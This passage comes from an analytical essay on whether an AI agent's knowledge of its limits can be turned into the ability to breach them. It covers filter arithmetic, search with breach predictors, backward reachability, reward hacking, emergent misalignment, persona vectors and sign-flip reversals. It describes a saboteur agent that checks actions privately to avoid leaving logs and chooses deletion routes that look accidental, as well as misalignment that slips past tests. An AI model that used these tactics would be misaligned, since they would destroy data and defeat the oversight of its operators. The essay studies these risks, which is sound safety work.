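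With no filter, an agent that picks at random has a risk of 0.25 + *m* × 0.25 × *W*, where *m* is the chance of a bad motive and *W* is the relative harm of a deliberate breach. With the filter that accepts four actions, accidents disappear and the risk is *m* × 0.5 × *W*. This filter lowers the risk if *m* × *W* is less than 1, while a perfect breach predictor lowers it only if *m* × *W* is less than one third. In general, the limit is the number of rejected actions divided by the number accepted, so more cautious filters have higher limits. A filter that accepts only one action lowers the risk if *m* × *W* is less than 7.

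The drawback is that the agent also refuses some harmless work, which the formula leaves out. This loss can be small when breaches are rare. If only one action in a thousand is a breach, and the filter rejects it but accepts 900 of the others, a randomly chosen rejected action has a one in a hundred chance of being the breach. The chance rises to one in ten only when the filter accepts 990. An agent could therefore use most of its freedom and still have learned little about which action is the breach.

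### Where the calculation stops working

These percentages assume that the agent has no information except the filter's verdicts. A language model that sees a rejected command to delete the invoice folder can guess the reason from the folder's name. The filter may also give its reasons, as Weld and Etzioni's "violation" function did. An agent that can read those reasons has much more information than one that sees only "accepted" or "rejected".

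Repeated attempts help a saboteur as well. An agent that carries out two of the four rejected actions commits at least one breach five times out of six. Only two of the four are harmless, so an agent that carries out three is certain to commit a breach. Without the filter, it would need seven actions to be certain. A cautious filter therefore protects the records best when someone notices the first rejected action the agent tries and stops the agent there.

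A filter that examines actions one at a time can also fail to enforce the rule. Moving the invoices into the temporary folder deletes nothing, and emptying that folder is normally harmless, but emptying it after the move destroys the invoices. To prevent this, the filter has to check each action against the server's current state or approve whole plans. The number of possible plans grows quickly with their length, so a filter that is cautious about all of them will reject a lot of ordinary work.

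Finally, a cautious filter works only if the agent has a safe option. An agent can usually obey a prohibition by doing nothing. But if the company also requires the agent to stop the disk from filling up, and none of the actions the filter accepts frees enough space, refusing all the others is also a breach. The agent then has to find out what the doubtful actions do, and each one it clears brings it closer to knowing which are breaches.

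## How hard it is to turn a detector of breaches into a producer of them

The proof that a perfect breach predictor identifies a breach assumes an agent that has already considered every action. A real breach predictor classifies only the actions it is given. An agent that wants a breach must therefore propose actions, check each one, and keep the first that the predictor flags.

### Guessing and checking

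Let *p* be the chance that a proposed action is a breach, and suppose the proposals are independent. The agent always makes one check, and with probability 1 − *p* it finds no breach and has to start again. The expected number of checks, *E*, therefore satisfies *E* = 1 + (1 − *p*) × *E*, which gives *E* = 1/*p*. On the file server, where two of the eight actions are breaches, the agent needs four checks on average. If only one action in a million were a breach, it would need a million checks on average, which would take about 17 minutes at a thousand checks a second.

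If each check independently has probability *p* of finding a breach, the chance of finding at least one in *k* checks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same expression for an AI model that makes *k* attempts at a problem. A saboteur needs about 3/*p* checks for a 95 percent chance of success. A tester needs as many clean runs to show with 95 percent confidence that an agent's failure rate is below *p*, but has to run the whole agent each time, while the saboteur only has to run the predictor.

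Checking an action is also safer for a saboteur than trying it, because someone may notice a failed attempt. An agent with a predictor inside its own network could check a million actions and try only the one flagged, so the server's logs would record nothing until that attempt. If the predictor runs as a separate service, the company can at least count the agent's queries and see what they were about.

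Some checkers are almost useless for finding what they detect. Suppose a secret 128-bit key unlocks a command that erases the company's backups, and the rule forbids entering the key. The server stores only a scrambled version of the key, made with a function that is easy to compute but that nobody knows how to reverse. The agent can check any key by scrambling it and comparing the result with the stored version. But there are 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. At a trillion checks a second, trying them all would take about 10^19 years, almost 800 million times the age of the universe.

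By Hintikka's definition of knowledge, this agent already knows the key, because the scrambled version rules out every other key. But his definition ignores the time needed to work out what follows from what one knows. The one-line proof therefore leaves a gap in the dual-use argument, because an agent may be able to recognise every breach and still be unable to find one.

The key is hard to find partly because the checker returns only yes or no. If it returned the number of correct digits out of 128, the agent could start with all zeros, change one digit at a time, keep each change that raised the score, and have the key after at most 129 checks. A predictor that grades actions by how close they come to a breach can therefore be far more useful to a saboteur than one that only flags breaches.

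Most rules are much easier to break than the one about the key, because an agent rarely has to guess blindly. The difficulty depends on what share of the agent's own proposals are breaches, and an agent that knows what file names and commands mean can make that share large. A good language model asked for a command that would delete the payroll archive might need only a few tries, even without a breach predictor. The predictor helps a saboteur most when breaches are rare even among its best guesses but common enough to find in a feasible search.

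### Working backwards from a breach

Many breaches take several moves, and then the agent has to find a route as well as recognise the last step. Suppose that the file server can be in five states:

- A is normal operation, from which the server can go to B or C.
- B is maintenance mode, from which it can go to A or D.
- C is idle, from which it can go to A or stay at C.
- D is maintenance mode with the payroll archive linked to the temporary folder, from which it can go to B or X.
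- X is the breach, in which the clean-up script has deleted the archive.

If the agent makes every move, it can keep the rule by refusing to go from D to X, because it can always go back to B instead. Its breach predictor only has to recognise that one move. The agent gets the route A-B-D-X from its general map of the server, which it needs for ordinary work.

The map helps a saboteur more than the predictor does. An agent that starts at A and picks each move at random takes 18 moves on average to reach X. With the predictor, it still moves at random but recognises and takes the forbidden move when it gets to D, which lowers the average to 11. With the map, it needs three moves.

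Now suppose the server runs the clean-up script by itself at unpredictable times, so chance decides what happens at D. The agent can no longer refuse the last move, so it must avoid D to keep the rule. It can only learn this by working backwards from X.

*Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026) describes the standard way to find the positions from which an adversary can force a defender into an unsafe position. The procedure starts with the set of unsafe positions. It then adds any position where the adversary has a move into the set, and any position where all of the defender's moves lead into it, and repeats this until the set stops growing. An agent that wants a guarantee can treat chance as the adversary, since it has to allow for anything that might happen.

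| Who moves | Unsafe positions | Move the agent must refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The agent everywhere | X | D to X |
| Chance at D, the agent elsewhere | D, X | B to D |
| Chance at B and D, the agent elsewhere | B, D, X | A to B |

In the bottom row, the server may also link the archive on its own during maintenance, so even B is too risky. The procedure adds D, then B, which is the route to the breach in reverse. Hsain and Almuhammadi record the round in which each position joined the set, because it shows how many moves away a violation is. A saboteur with that record could reach a violation by moving each time to a position from an earlier round. Here the dual-use argument holds in a strong form, because the calculation that keeps the agent safe also produces a route to the breach.

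It has also found a way that is easy to deny. When chance moves at D, a saboteur only has to link the archive and wait. The logs would show a maintenance step followed by a routine clean-up, which looks just like an accident.

The saboteur does give up some control. If the script runs on half of the saboteur's visits to D, the saboteur needs two visits on average. It has no plan that is certain to work by a fixed time, so by the logicians' strict definition it does not know how to delete the archive, although it will almost certainly succeed if it keeps trying.

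Park and Tu (2026) explain in *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* how engineers do the same kind of calculation for machines that move continuously, such as a drone that has to stay between a floor and a ceiling. For each starting point, engineers calculate how close the drone would come to a collision if it steered as well as possible against the worst possible disturbance, such as wind. From these values, they can work out both the best steering and the worst disturbance. To make the drone reach a set of positions instead of avoiding it, they swap the roles of the steering and the disturbance and use the same method.

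For a small map, working backwards takes little computation, since the effort grows in proportion to the number of positions and moves. Continuous systems are harder. A grid with 100 points along each of six dimensions already has a trillion points, so Park and Tu train a neural network to approximate the values. Where nobody can calculate the values well, neither a saboteur nor a careful agent can use them.

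Designers can also do the calculation themselves and give the agent only the result. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) puts a "shield" either before a learning agent, to limit its choices, or after it, to check them. On the file server, a shield for the case where chance moves at D would let the agent go from B only to A, and the agent would not need to know why. If it also had the map, though, it could see that the shield had removed the move to D and might guess that something important lay beyond D.

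### A toxicity predictor put to the opposite use

The best-known attempt to turn a detector of harm into a producer comes from drug discovery. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, had software that invented molecules and scored them as possible drugs. The software normally penalised molecules it predicted to be toxic. For a talk at a conference on chemical and biological weapons, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues made it reward predicted toxicity instead. In under six hours it produced 40,000 molecules that scored above their chosen threshold. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, some were known chemical weapons and many were new.

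The team published the result in 2022. It is good evidence that reversing the use of a predictor can take little work. But the company already had a program for proposing molecules, and the predictor's graded scores guided that program. The checker for the secret key has no such program to guide and gives no graded scores.

Nobody made or tested any of the molecules, so the 40,000 are only predicted to be toxic. The known weapons among them suggest that the predictions had some validity, but they do not show how many of the new molecules would be as harmful as predicted.

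A predictor that is good enough for avoiding harm can still be a poor tool for causing it. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is a breach, and that a predictor flags every breach along with 1 percent of the innocent actions. A careful agent that refuses everything flagged avoids all breaches and loses only 1 percent of its harmless options. But the predictor flags about ten innocent actions for every breach, so a saboteur that picks a flagged action at random succeeds only about once in 11 tries. On a file server, it might be able to make that many tries. False alarms protect against misuse much better where each try is slow, expensive or easy to notice.

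Outside experts disagreed about what the experiment meant in practice. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not be in practice. She thought regulating such software could be premature without evidence that it made weapons easier to develop. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought producing so many candidates so quickly could still speed up development. These views are compatible, because a faster search for candidates makes success more likely only if the search was the main obstacle.

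### Training a producer with a checker

Guessing and checking makes no use of failed guesses. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and receives a reward for the good ones, and training adjusts it to make similar attempts more often. A checker can be used to train a producer in this way when a program can award the reward automatically.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows how far this can go. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on problems in mathematics, programming and logic, without first showing it worked examples of human reasoning. A program compared the model's final mathematics answers with the correct ones and ran its code against a set of tests. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, the model's average score rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent. It reached 86.7 percent when it answered each problem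 several times and only its most common answer counted. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives a lower score after training, 71.0 percent, which comes from the first version of DeepSeek's paper.

For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. Training then compared each answer's reward with the average for the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

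Suppose two of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.125, and each correct answer has an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. The adjustment makes the correct answers much more likely and the wrong ones slightly less likely. Over 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, the model wrote more than five million answers.

A breach predictor is more like the tests used for computer code than the stored answers used in mathematics, because a test can recognise a correct program without containing one. The training method doesn't require the checker to detect something good. If a breach predictor replaced the tests and the training rewarded flagged actions, the agent should get better at producing them. Someone would have to set up the training that way, on purpose or by mistake.

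An agent trained to trigger an unreliable breach predictor might learn to produce harmless actions that look like breaches, so its measured success rate would overstate the danger. Many breach predictors are neural networks, which DeepSeek avoided using to score reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit flaws in such scores, a problem known as reward hacking.

### Sharper aim or new abilities

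Researchers disagree about whether such training gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. New abilities would give a saboteur a chance of success where there was practically none, while more reliable use of existing ones would raise a small *p*.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with the base models they had started from. They gave both up to hundreds of tries at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any try succeeded. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them with many. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 tries. In one of their own training runs, the score with a single try rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems solved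 within 256 tries fell.

Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce. They acknowledged that with an astronomical number of tries, even random text would eventually contain a solution, just as random guessing would eventually find the 128-bit key. So whether a model "can" produce something depends on how many tries it gets. Their comparison used practical numbers of tries, such as 128 or 1,024.

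Even if training only sharpens existing abilities, it could help a saboteur a great deal. An agent that raises its chance of success from one in 1,000 to one in two cuts its expected number of tries from 1,000 to two. This improvement matters most when the agent has no predictor for testing its ideas privately and the company would stop it after one failed attempt.

Some newer research supports the sharpening view. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) examined 20 trained models and found that most of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit and getting answers right more reliably. Problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight tries added at most 2.1 percentage points to the score. Yang also looked more closely at 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and just 3.5 percent of these successes held up.

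A small change can also turn a weak producer into a strong one. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but substituted the trained model's first choice of next token whenever it differed from the base model's. This happened for about 4 percent of tokens. The base model's score rose from 10.0 to 18.4 percent, close to the trained model's 19.3. Just making the base model begin with "Alright" raised its score to 13.2 percent. Each substituted token affected everything the base model wrote afterwards, so a few choices changed whole solutions. An agent that seldom produces a working plan for a breach may therefore need to change only a few decisions to produce one often.

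When the starting model never succeeds, it can't learn from a checker that only returns yes or no. If all 16 of its answers to a problem are wrong, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero and the model doesn't change. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that this happens on the problems where a model most needs help. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Foster and colleagues that, in many cases, reinforcement learning can succeed only if the base model already covers the desired outputs well. By this reasoning, training an agent against the yes-or-no checker for the secret key would not help it find the key, however long the training ran.

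Partial credit can overcome this obstacle for some tasks. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on programming puzzles in a language they had invented, so it could not have seen the solutions. On one family of puzzles, the model solved none in 128 tries, and training with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. Sun and colleagues then rewarded it for each test its program passed. That alone almost never led to a complete solution, but it gave the model a starting point. When they switched back to the pass-or-fail reward, its success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 steps and then rose suddenly, and the model eventually solved every puzzle in the test set.

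A few examples from a teacher can also get reinforcement learning started. Cai and colleagues found the problems at the edge of each model's ability, showed the model worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share of problems the models could solve in 256 tries was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered that share by half a point.

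Other results also go against a pure sharpening view. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a model learned to write formal descriptions of what a program should do. With 256 tries, it solved 96.3 percent of the test problems, compared with 85.7 percent for the starting model. It solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. The sharpening view describes many published models well, but a checker can teach more than sharpening. How useful a breach predictor would be for training a saboteur depends partly on whether the agent already produces any breaches and whether the predictor would reward near misses.

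In a long plan, small improvements at each step multiply. Suppose destroying the payroll records takes five steps, such as finding the backups and deleting them in the right order. If an agent gets each step right 30 percent of the time, independently of the others, it completes the plan about once in 400 attempts. At 70 percent, it succeeds about once in six. Wang and colleagues use these probabilities to explain how practice on simple operations can produce what looks like a new ability. They trained models only on single-step algebra problems and then tested them on chains of two to five steps, where success closely followed the combined chance of getting every step right. An agent could become much better at a complicated breach through ordinary training on server maintenance, without a breach predictor or any reward for breaking rules.

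Searching a base model's outputs can also take more tries than sampling from a trained model. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared the two for models that draw pictures from written requests. Averaged over 398 requests, one picture from a trained model was worth about eight from the base model, provided that someone could always pick out a correct picture if there was one. The difference varied widely between tasks. When a request specified where objects should be, such as one to the left of another, eight pictures from the base model included a correct one only 52 percent of the time, while a single picture from the trained model was correct 92 percent of the time. With 128 tries per request, the trained model satisfied 20 requests that the base model did not, but with 1,024 tries the base model satisfied half of those.

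Bhatnagar estimated that 1,000 hours of training on a graphics processor would save computing time overall only after about 134,000 requests, compared with drawing 16 pictures for each request and keeping the best. A saboteur usually needs just one breach, so it has little reason to train if its own guesses are good enough for a search to succeed.

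## Whether a small fault can turn knowledge of a limit against it

An agent's wish to keep the rule protects the records only if it survives software updates, further training and programmers' mistakes. The motivational reply assumes that it will. A reversal is a small change or error that makes a system pursue what its designers built it to avoid. In the formula for risk, the chance of a reversal is part of *m*, the chance that the agent aims at a breach. If deliberate breaches are 100 times worse than accidents, the file server can tolerate an *m* of only about one in 300. A fault that reversed one agent in 100 would therefore make even a perfect breach predictor do more harm than good.

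### One sign away

Suppose a function *V* scores each outcome by how much people would value it, giving 10 to freeing space with the records safe, 0 to doing nothing and −100 to losing the payroll archive. An agent that maximises *V* frees the space safely. If a fault puts a minus sign in front of *V*, the scores become −10, 0 and 100, and the same agent deletes the archive. A one-line change of this kind turned Vanderelst and Winfield's helpful robot into a harmful one.

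In Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky argues that designers should keep an advanced AI far from this kind of error. A "hyperexistential" risk is the risk of an outcome worse than everyone dying quickly. An AI with a full description of what people value would be one sign change away from seeking such outcomes. Extortion is a second danger, because the lowest point of *V* is also the most effective threat anyone could make against the AI.

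The argument holds even if nobody writes *V* down. If designers told the AI to work out for itself what people value, whatever it learned that was enough to identify *V* would also identify the minima of *V*. As with the 128-bit key, an agent may be able to recognise something without being able to find it. That gives less protection here, because an agent that maximises *V* already has a method of searching for high scores, and the reversed agent can use it to search for low ones. The reversed agent would also know which breach was worst, which it couldn't learn from a predictor that only answers yes or no.

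### A decoy for the worst outcome

One possible patch is to add a decoy, *D*, so that the AI maximises *U* = *V* + *D*. The decoy gives an enormous negative score to something harmless, such as a piece of paper with a meaningless code on it. If the sign of *U* flips, the AI fills the universe with these pieces of paper. This would still kill everyone, but it would be no worse than any other runaway goal. Anyone trying to extort the AI would also have to threaten to make the paper, rather than to harm people.

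Yudkowsky thought the patch would fail if the AI could design its own successor. Hardly anyone would write that code on paper if *D* had not singled it out, so the easiest way for an AI to prevent such papers would be to leave *D* out of its successor. The successor would then have *V* without the decoy. As a repair, he considered using a decoy event that nobody minds and that would sometimes happen even without *D*, so that deleting *D* would not prevent it. But designers would have to weight the event so that the AI spent only a little effort on preventing it.

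His preferred solution was for an early AI never to represent the worst outcomes. It would avoid every side effect its operators had not approved, so it would avoid the terrible ones without having a description of them. If it learned from examples, the people labelling them would give death and anything worse the same label.

Suppose the file server has 1,000 forbidden outcomes, one of which is a disaster. If *V* ranks them, a reversed agent will choose the disaster every time. If they all have the same score and the agent picks among them at random, it will choose the disaster once in 1,000 times on average. Giving them all the same score does not prevent a reversal, but it lowers *W*, the relative harm of a deliberate breach.

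One reader commenting on the page objected that an AI like this would be indifferent if it ever had to choose between a catastrophe and something far worse. Another found it hard to imagine a way of learning what people value that didn't teach just as much about what they disvalue. To find out whether someone values eating a cheeseburger, the AI has to compare eating one with not eating one, and to find out whether someone values being free of pain, it has to compare that with being in pain.

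The single label partly answers the second objection, since it allows comparisons between ordinary outcomes and leaves out only those between the very worst. But the label works only if designers control everything the AI learns from, and a language model trained on a large part of the Internet has read about many kinds of cruelty. Yudkowsky also warned that some simple fault might lead an AI with coarse labels to the full *V*.

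He conceded that a design's closeness to a bad one is not usually a reason to worry. A calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is very close to one that returns −34, and engineers just try to prevent the error. He thought prevention was probably the best anyone could do about ordinary catastrophes, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that would destroy it. Keeping a greater distance makes sense for outcomes so bad that even a tiny probability matters, and so unusual that designers can avoid describing them. Losing a payroll archive is not that severe, and the company has to describe the loss to an agent that must prevent it.

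### A sign error in training GPT-2

In 2019 Daniel Ziegler and his colleagues at OpenAI were using human ratings to train GPT-2, an early language model, to continue text in a chosen style, such as a cheerful one. The training rewarded text that human raters would prefer, and a penalty kept the model's writing close to ordinary language. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how a programmer reorganised some code and introduced a bug that reversed the training run by flipping the sign of the reward.

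Flipping the sign of the reward would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model kept writing natural language while training pushed it toward the lowest possible ratings. The researchers had told the raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when the training had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggested that an equivalent of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets workers stop a production line, could have prevented this by allowing any rater to halt the training.

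The instruction about explicit text determined what the bug produced, though it did not cause the bug. The ratings marked explicit text as the worst kind, so the reversed training pushed the model towards producing it. This matches Yudkowsky's argument that a description of what to avoid can become a target. However, the error reversed a training process rather than a finished agent, so the model needed time to learn the bad behaviour, and someone monitoring the training could have stopped it.

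### Characters and their opposites

Most language models have no explicit *V* whose sign could flip, but Cleo Nardo's 2023 essay on the "Waluigi effect" proposed another way they could be reversed. The effect is named after Luigi's wicked counterpart in Nintendo's Mario games. Nardo claimed that after developers train a model to have a desirable property, it becomes easier to get the model to show the exact opposite.

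The main reason Nardo gave is that a character takes a lot of information to describe, but reversing it takes very little:

*K*(opposite | character) ≪ *K*(opposite)

Here *K* is the length of the shortest description, and the left-hand side is the length when the character has already been described. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it takes 30 bits to pick out a scrupulous records clerk from all the characters a model can imitate. Picking out a clerk who secretly wants to destroy the records might also take about 30 bits from scratch, but only three more once the scrupulous clerk has been described. If each bit halves the probability, describing the scrupulous clerk raises the saboteur's probability from about one in a billion to one in eight. Nardo also pointed out that stories often pair a hero with a villain, and that a forum with a banner forbidding a topic has probably had people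 discussing it.

Critics thought the evidence was weak. Much of it came from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in early 2023 reportedly wrote a story about itself in which it wanted to be free and break its rules. One critic suggested that poor training could explain this, and cited ChatGPT as a model that training had made harder to manipulate. More capable models also follow unusual prompts better, which might look like the Waluigi effect. The critic wanted Nardo to register predictions in advance and compare models blindly before and after training.

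Others questioned the theory because many characters have no exact opposite. The opposite of a Christian preacher, for example, could be a Satanist, an atheist or a nihilist. Another objection was that a model trained on a wide range of text has already learned what "kind" and "unkind" mean, so training it to be kind should not make unkindness any easier to describe. On this view, Nardo's inequality matters only for complicated characters that the model had not already learned.

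Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, modeled the effect mathematically. They treat a model as a combination of smaller agents, each of which assigns probabilities to what comes next. The combined probability of an outcome is proportional to the product of the agents' probabilities, each raised to the power of that agent's weight. In this theory, bringing out a benevolent agent induces a hostile counterpart. They also proved that deliberately bringing out the hostile agent and then suppressing it reduces misalignment more, to a first approximation, than only strengthening the benevolent one. The result shows the effect is coherent, but it isn't the blind comparison the critic asked for.

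### Narrow training with broad effects

Better evidence of reversal came from experiments that were not designed to test Nardo's claim. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not mention the flaws. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley's team called this "emergent misalignment".

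The effect varied considerably. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that misaligned answers made up 20 percent on eight questions that Betley's team had picked out afterwards, but 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance. They repeated the experiment on 12 open models, comparing training on insecure code with training on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became more misaligned in both of their training runs. One of these, DeepSeek-V3.1, completed the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" with "end the friendship" after training on secure code. After training on insecure code, it described threatening the person with a gun and shooting them.

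Most of the affected models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90 percent of the new skill. Training on reckless medical advice made all 12 models more misaligned, and stopping early could not prevent this without losing more of the skill.

Reversing the damage can be easy too, at least on the surface. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. But Dubiński and colleagues found that such repairs can hide the problem. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions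 less than 0.4 percent of the time. When they asked for the answers as a Python string, which resembled the training data, the figure rose to 25 percent. Misalignment also persisted after training on 10,000 further helpful examples, if the questions contained similar cues.

For the motivational reply, a partial reversal is more worrying than a complete one, which the first few tests would reveal. An agent whose motive has reversed only in situations that resemble one faulty batch of training data could complete the 900 clean runs needed to show that *m* is below one in 300.

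*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes evidence that the exact rates shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, so they should be treated with caution. It also says that researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects.

### Adding and subtracting a trait

One explanation is that the training strengthens a trait the model can already represent. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues found that traits such as evil or sycophancy correspond to directions in a model's internal activity, which they called persona vectors. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the method. Researchers prompt the model to behave in an evil way and record its average internal activity at one layer, a long list of numbers. They then do the same with prompts for harmless behaviour and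 subtract:

*v* = average activity when evil − average activity when harmless

Adding a multiple of *v* to the model's activity while it writes makes its answers more evil, and subtracting it makes them less so. *Persona Matters* (2026) can therefore steer a model towards good or evil by changing the sign of one coefficient. Wang and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-4o and called it a "toxic persona". Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it from models that had become misaligned suppressed the misalignment.

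This is the closest that language models come to *V* and −*V*. A researcher gets both directions from one subtraction, much as Aristotle's doctor understood disease from one account of health. A safety team that stores *v* to subtract it has what a saboteur would need to add it, and a sign error in the team's code would add it by accident.

To find out when these directions form, Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from 17 stages in the training of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The "evil" direction was already usable after 0.22 percent of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. A vector from that early point could still steer the finished assistant. The later training that made the model helpful and harmless therefore mainly reduced how strongly the model expressed a direction it already had.

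### Reversing a learned score

In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) came closer to Yudkowsky's example by reversing reward models, which score answers so that developers can use the scores to train other models. They wrote pairs of answers to everyday questions, one sound and the other plausible but harmful, and labelled the harmful one as better. Accidentally swapping two columns in an ordinary safety dataset would produce the same labels.

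They trained one reward model on 1,000 medical pairs and tested it on 799 new pairs from eight fields, including law and home repairs. Before training, it never preferred the harmful answer. Afterwards it did so 88 percent of the time, and a version trained on financial pairs did so more than 95 percent of the time. The same medical pairs had less effect on the language model from which the reward model was built, raising its rate from 25 percent to between 54 and 67 percent, depending on the training method.

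The reward model represents each answer as a direction and scores it higher the closer it lies to a scoring direction. At first, sound answers lay on average 78 degrees from the scoring direction and harmful ones 93 degrees. Training on harmful pairs barely changed the scoring direction but drew the two kinds of answer together, until the harmful ones were about one degree closer to the scoring direction than the sound ones. A control model, which learned to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers, also lost most of the original gap, but its harmful answers stayed about one degree further away, and it preferred the harmful answer in only 9.5 percent of pairs. Harmless narrow training may therefore leave a scorer nearer to reversal, although Puri and Prakash did not test whether a smaller gap makes reversal easier.

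The reversal was incomplete. On open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the two retrained versions preferred harmful answers only 17 and 37 percent of the time. On a standard safety test, their accuracy fell by 7 to 11 percentage points, whereas a true −*V* would have got nearly everything wrong.

### Does knowing the limit make reversal easier?

Most of these results show that reversal happens, but not that knowledge of the limit made it more likely. To show that, an experiment would have to put the same fault into agents that differ only in what they know about the limit.

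Wang and colleagues came close to this when they compared ordinary models with versions that had no safety training. When they trained GPT-4o on bad advice, the two versions became misaligned to a similar degree. When they used reinforcement learning to reward bad answers from another model, o3-mini, the version without safety training became more misaligned. Under Nardo's claim, the safety-trained version should have been the more misaligned one. But safety training is only one source of knowledge about limits, and both versions had already been pretrained on text about right and wrong. The comparison is evidence that teaching a model to respect limits does not make it easier to reverse, but it doesn't show much about a model that has never learned what the limits are.

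By contrast, Schreiber and Goldstein found that the better a model behaved before training on insecure code, the more its behaviour deteriorated (a correlation of −0.60), even after they allowed for its size. They acknowledged that better-behaved models might just be more sensitive to any further training. A model that already behaves badly also has less room to get worse.

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence that knowledge matters. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model on false but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. When trained on the mildest mathematical errors, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4 percent of the time. With the worst errors, it did so more than 60 percent of the time. In all four subjects, the more strongly the model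 had disbelieved the answers before training, the more misaligned it became.

Very wrong answers also differ from mild errors in that they are often absurd, like one trivia answer that placed the Eiffel Tower in the Gulf of Mexico. The team therefore also taught the model single false facts about current events in two ways. One set of training answers asserted the fact, and the other described a world in which it was true. The second method made the model believe the fact more, and for 11 of the 12 facts it caused less misalignment. A safety filter flagged at most 2.2 percent of any of these datasets.

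This fits Socrates' point that an ignorant man who gives a wrong answer is not lying. A model that gives a false answer is being deceitful if it knows better, but breaks no rule of honesty if it believes the answer. Its knowledge of the facts, rather than of the rule, is what makes the answer a breach. The two methods also used different wording, which may explain some of the difference. Wang and colleagues found that subtly bad advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously bad advice, although their scoring left out absurd answers, which were more common after obviously bad advice.

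If the finding holds, a routine update could cause a reversal. Suppose the company decides that the invoices no longer need protection and trains its agent to say so. The agent may learn this as a new fact, but it may also go on believing that the invoices are protected, in which case it has practiced saying what it thinks is false. It would answer a question about the invoices' protection the same way in either case, so the company would also have to check what the agent believed.

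## Whether learning about breaches changes what an agent wants

The motivational reply assumes that an agent can learn all about breaches without becoming more inclined to commit them. The calculations so far also keep *m*, the chance that the agent aims at a breach, fixed while its knowledge grows. This assumption is doubtful for a language model, because the training that gives it facts also shapes its conduct. A news story about an AI that wiped a company's records gives the model a fact, but also an example of how an AI behaves, which the model may imitate.

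Learning about breaches can raise *m* slightly and still reduce the total risk. Suppose a deliberate breach on the file server is 100 times worse than an accident, and *m* is one in 1,000 for an agent that can't recognise breaches and picks among the eight actions at random. Its total risk is 0.25 + 0.001 × 0.25 × 100, or 0.275. With a perfect breach predictor the risk is *m* × 100, so the knowledge reduces the total risk if *m* stays below 0.00275. This means *m* could double but not triple. If it started at one in 500, a 50% increase would cancel the benefit.

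### Documents about an AI that cheats

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reading about misconduct is enough to cause it. They studied reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way that defeats its purpose. They had the company's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two large sets of documents about a fictional Claude. In one set Claude always hacks its rewards when it can, and in the other it never does. The documents discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it, and both sets used words related to it about equally often.

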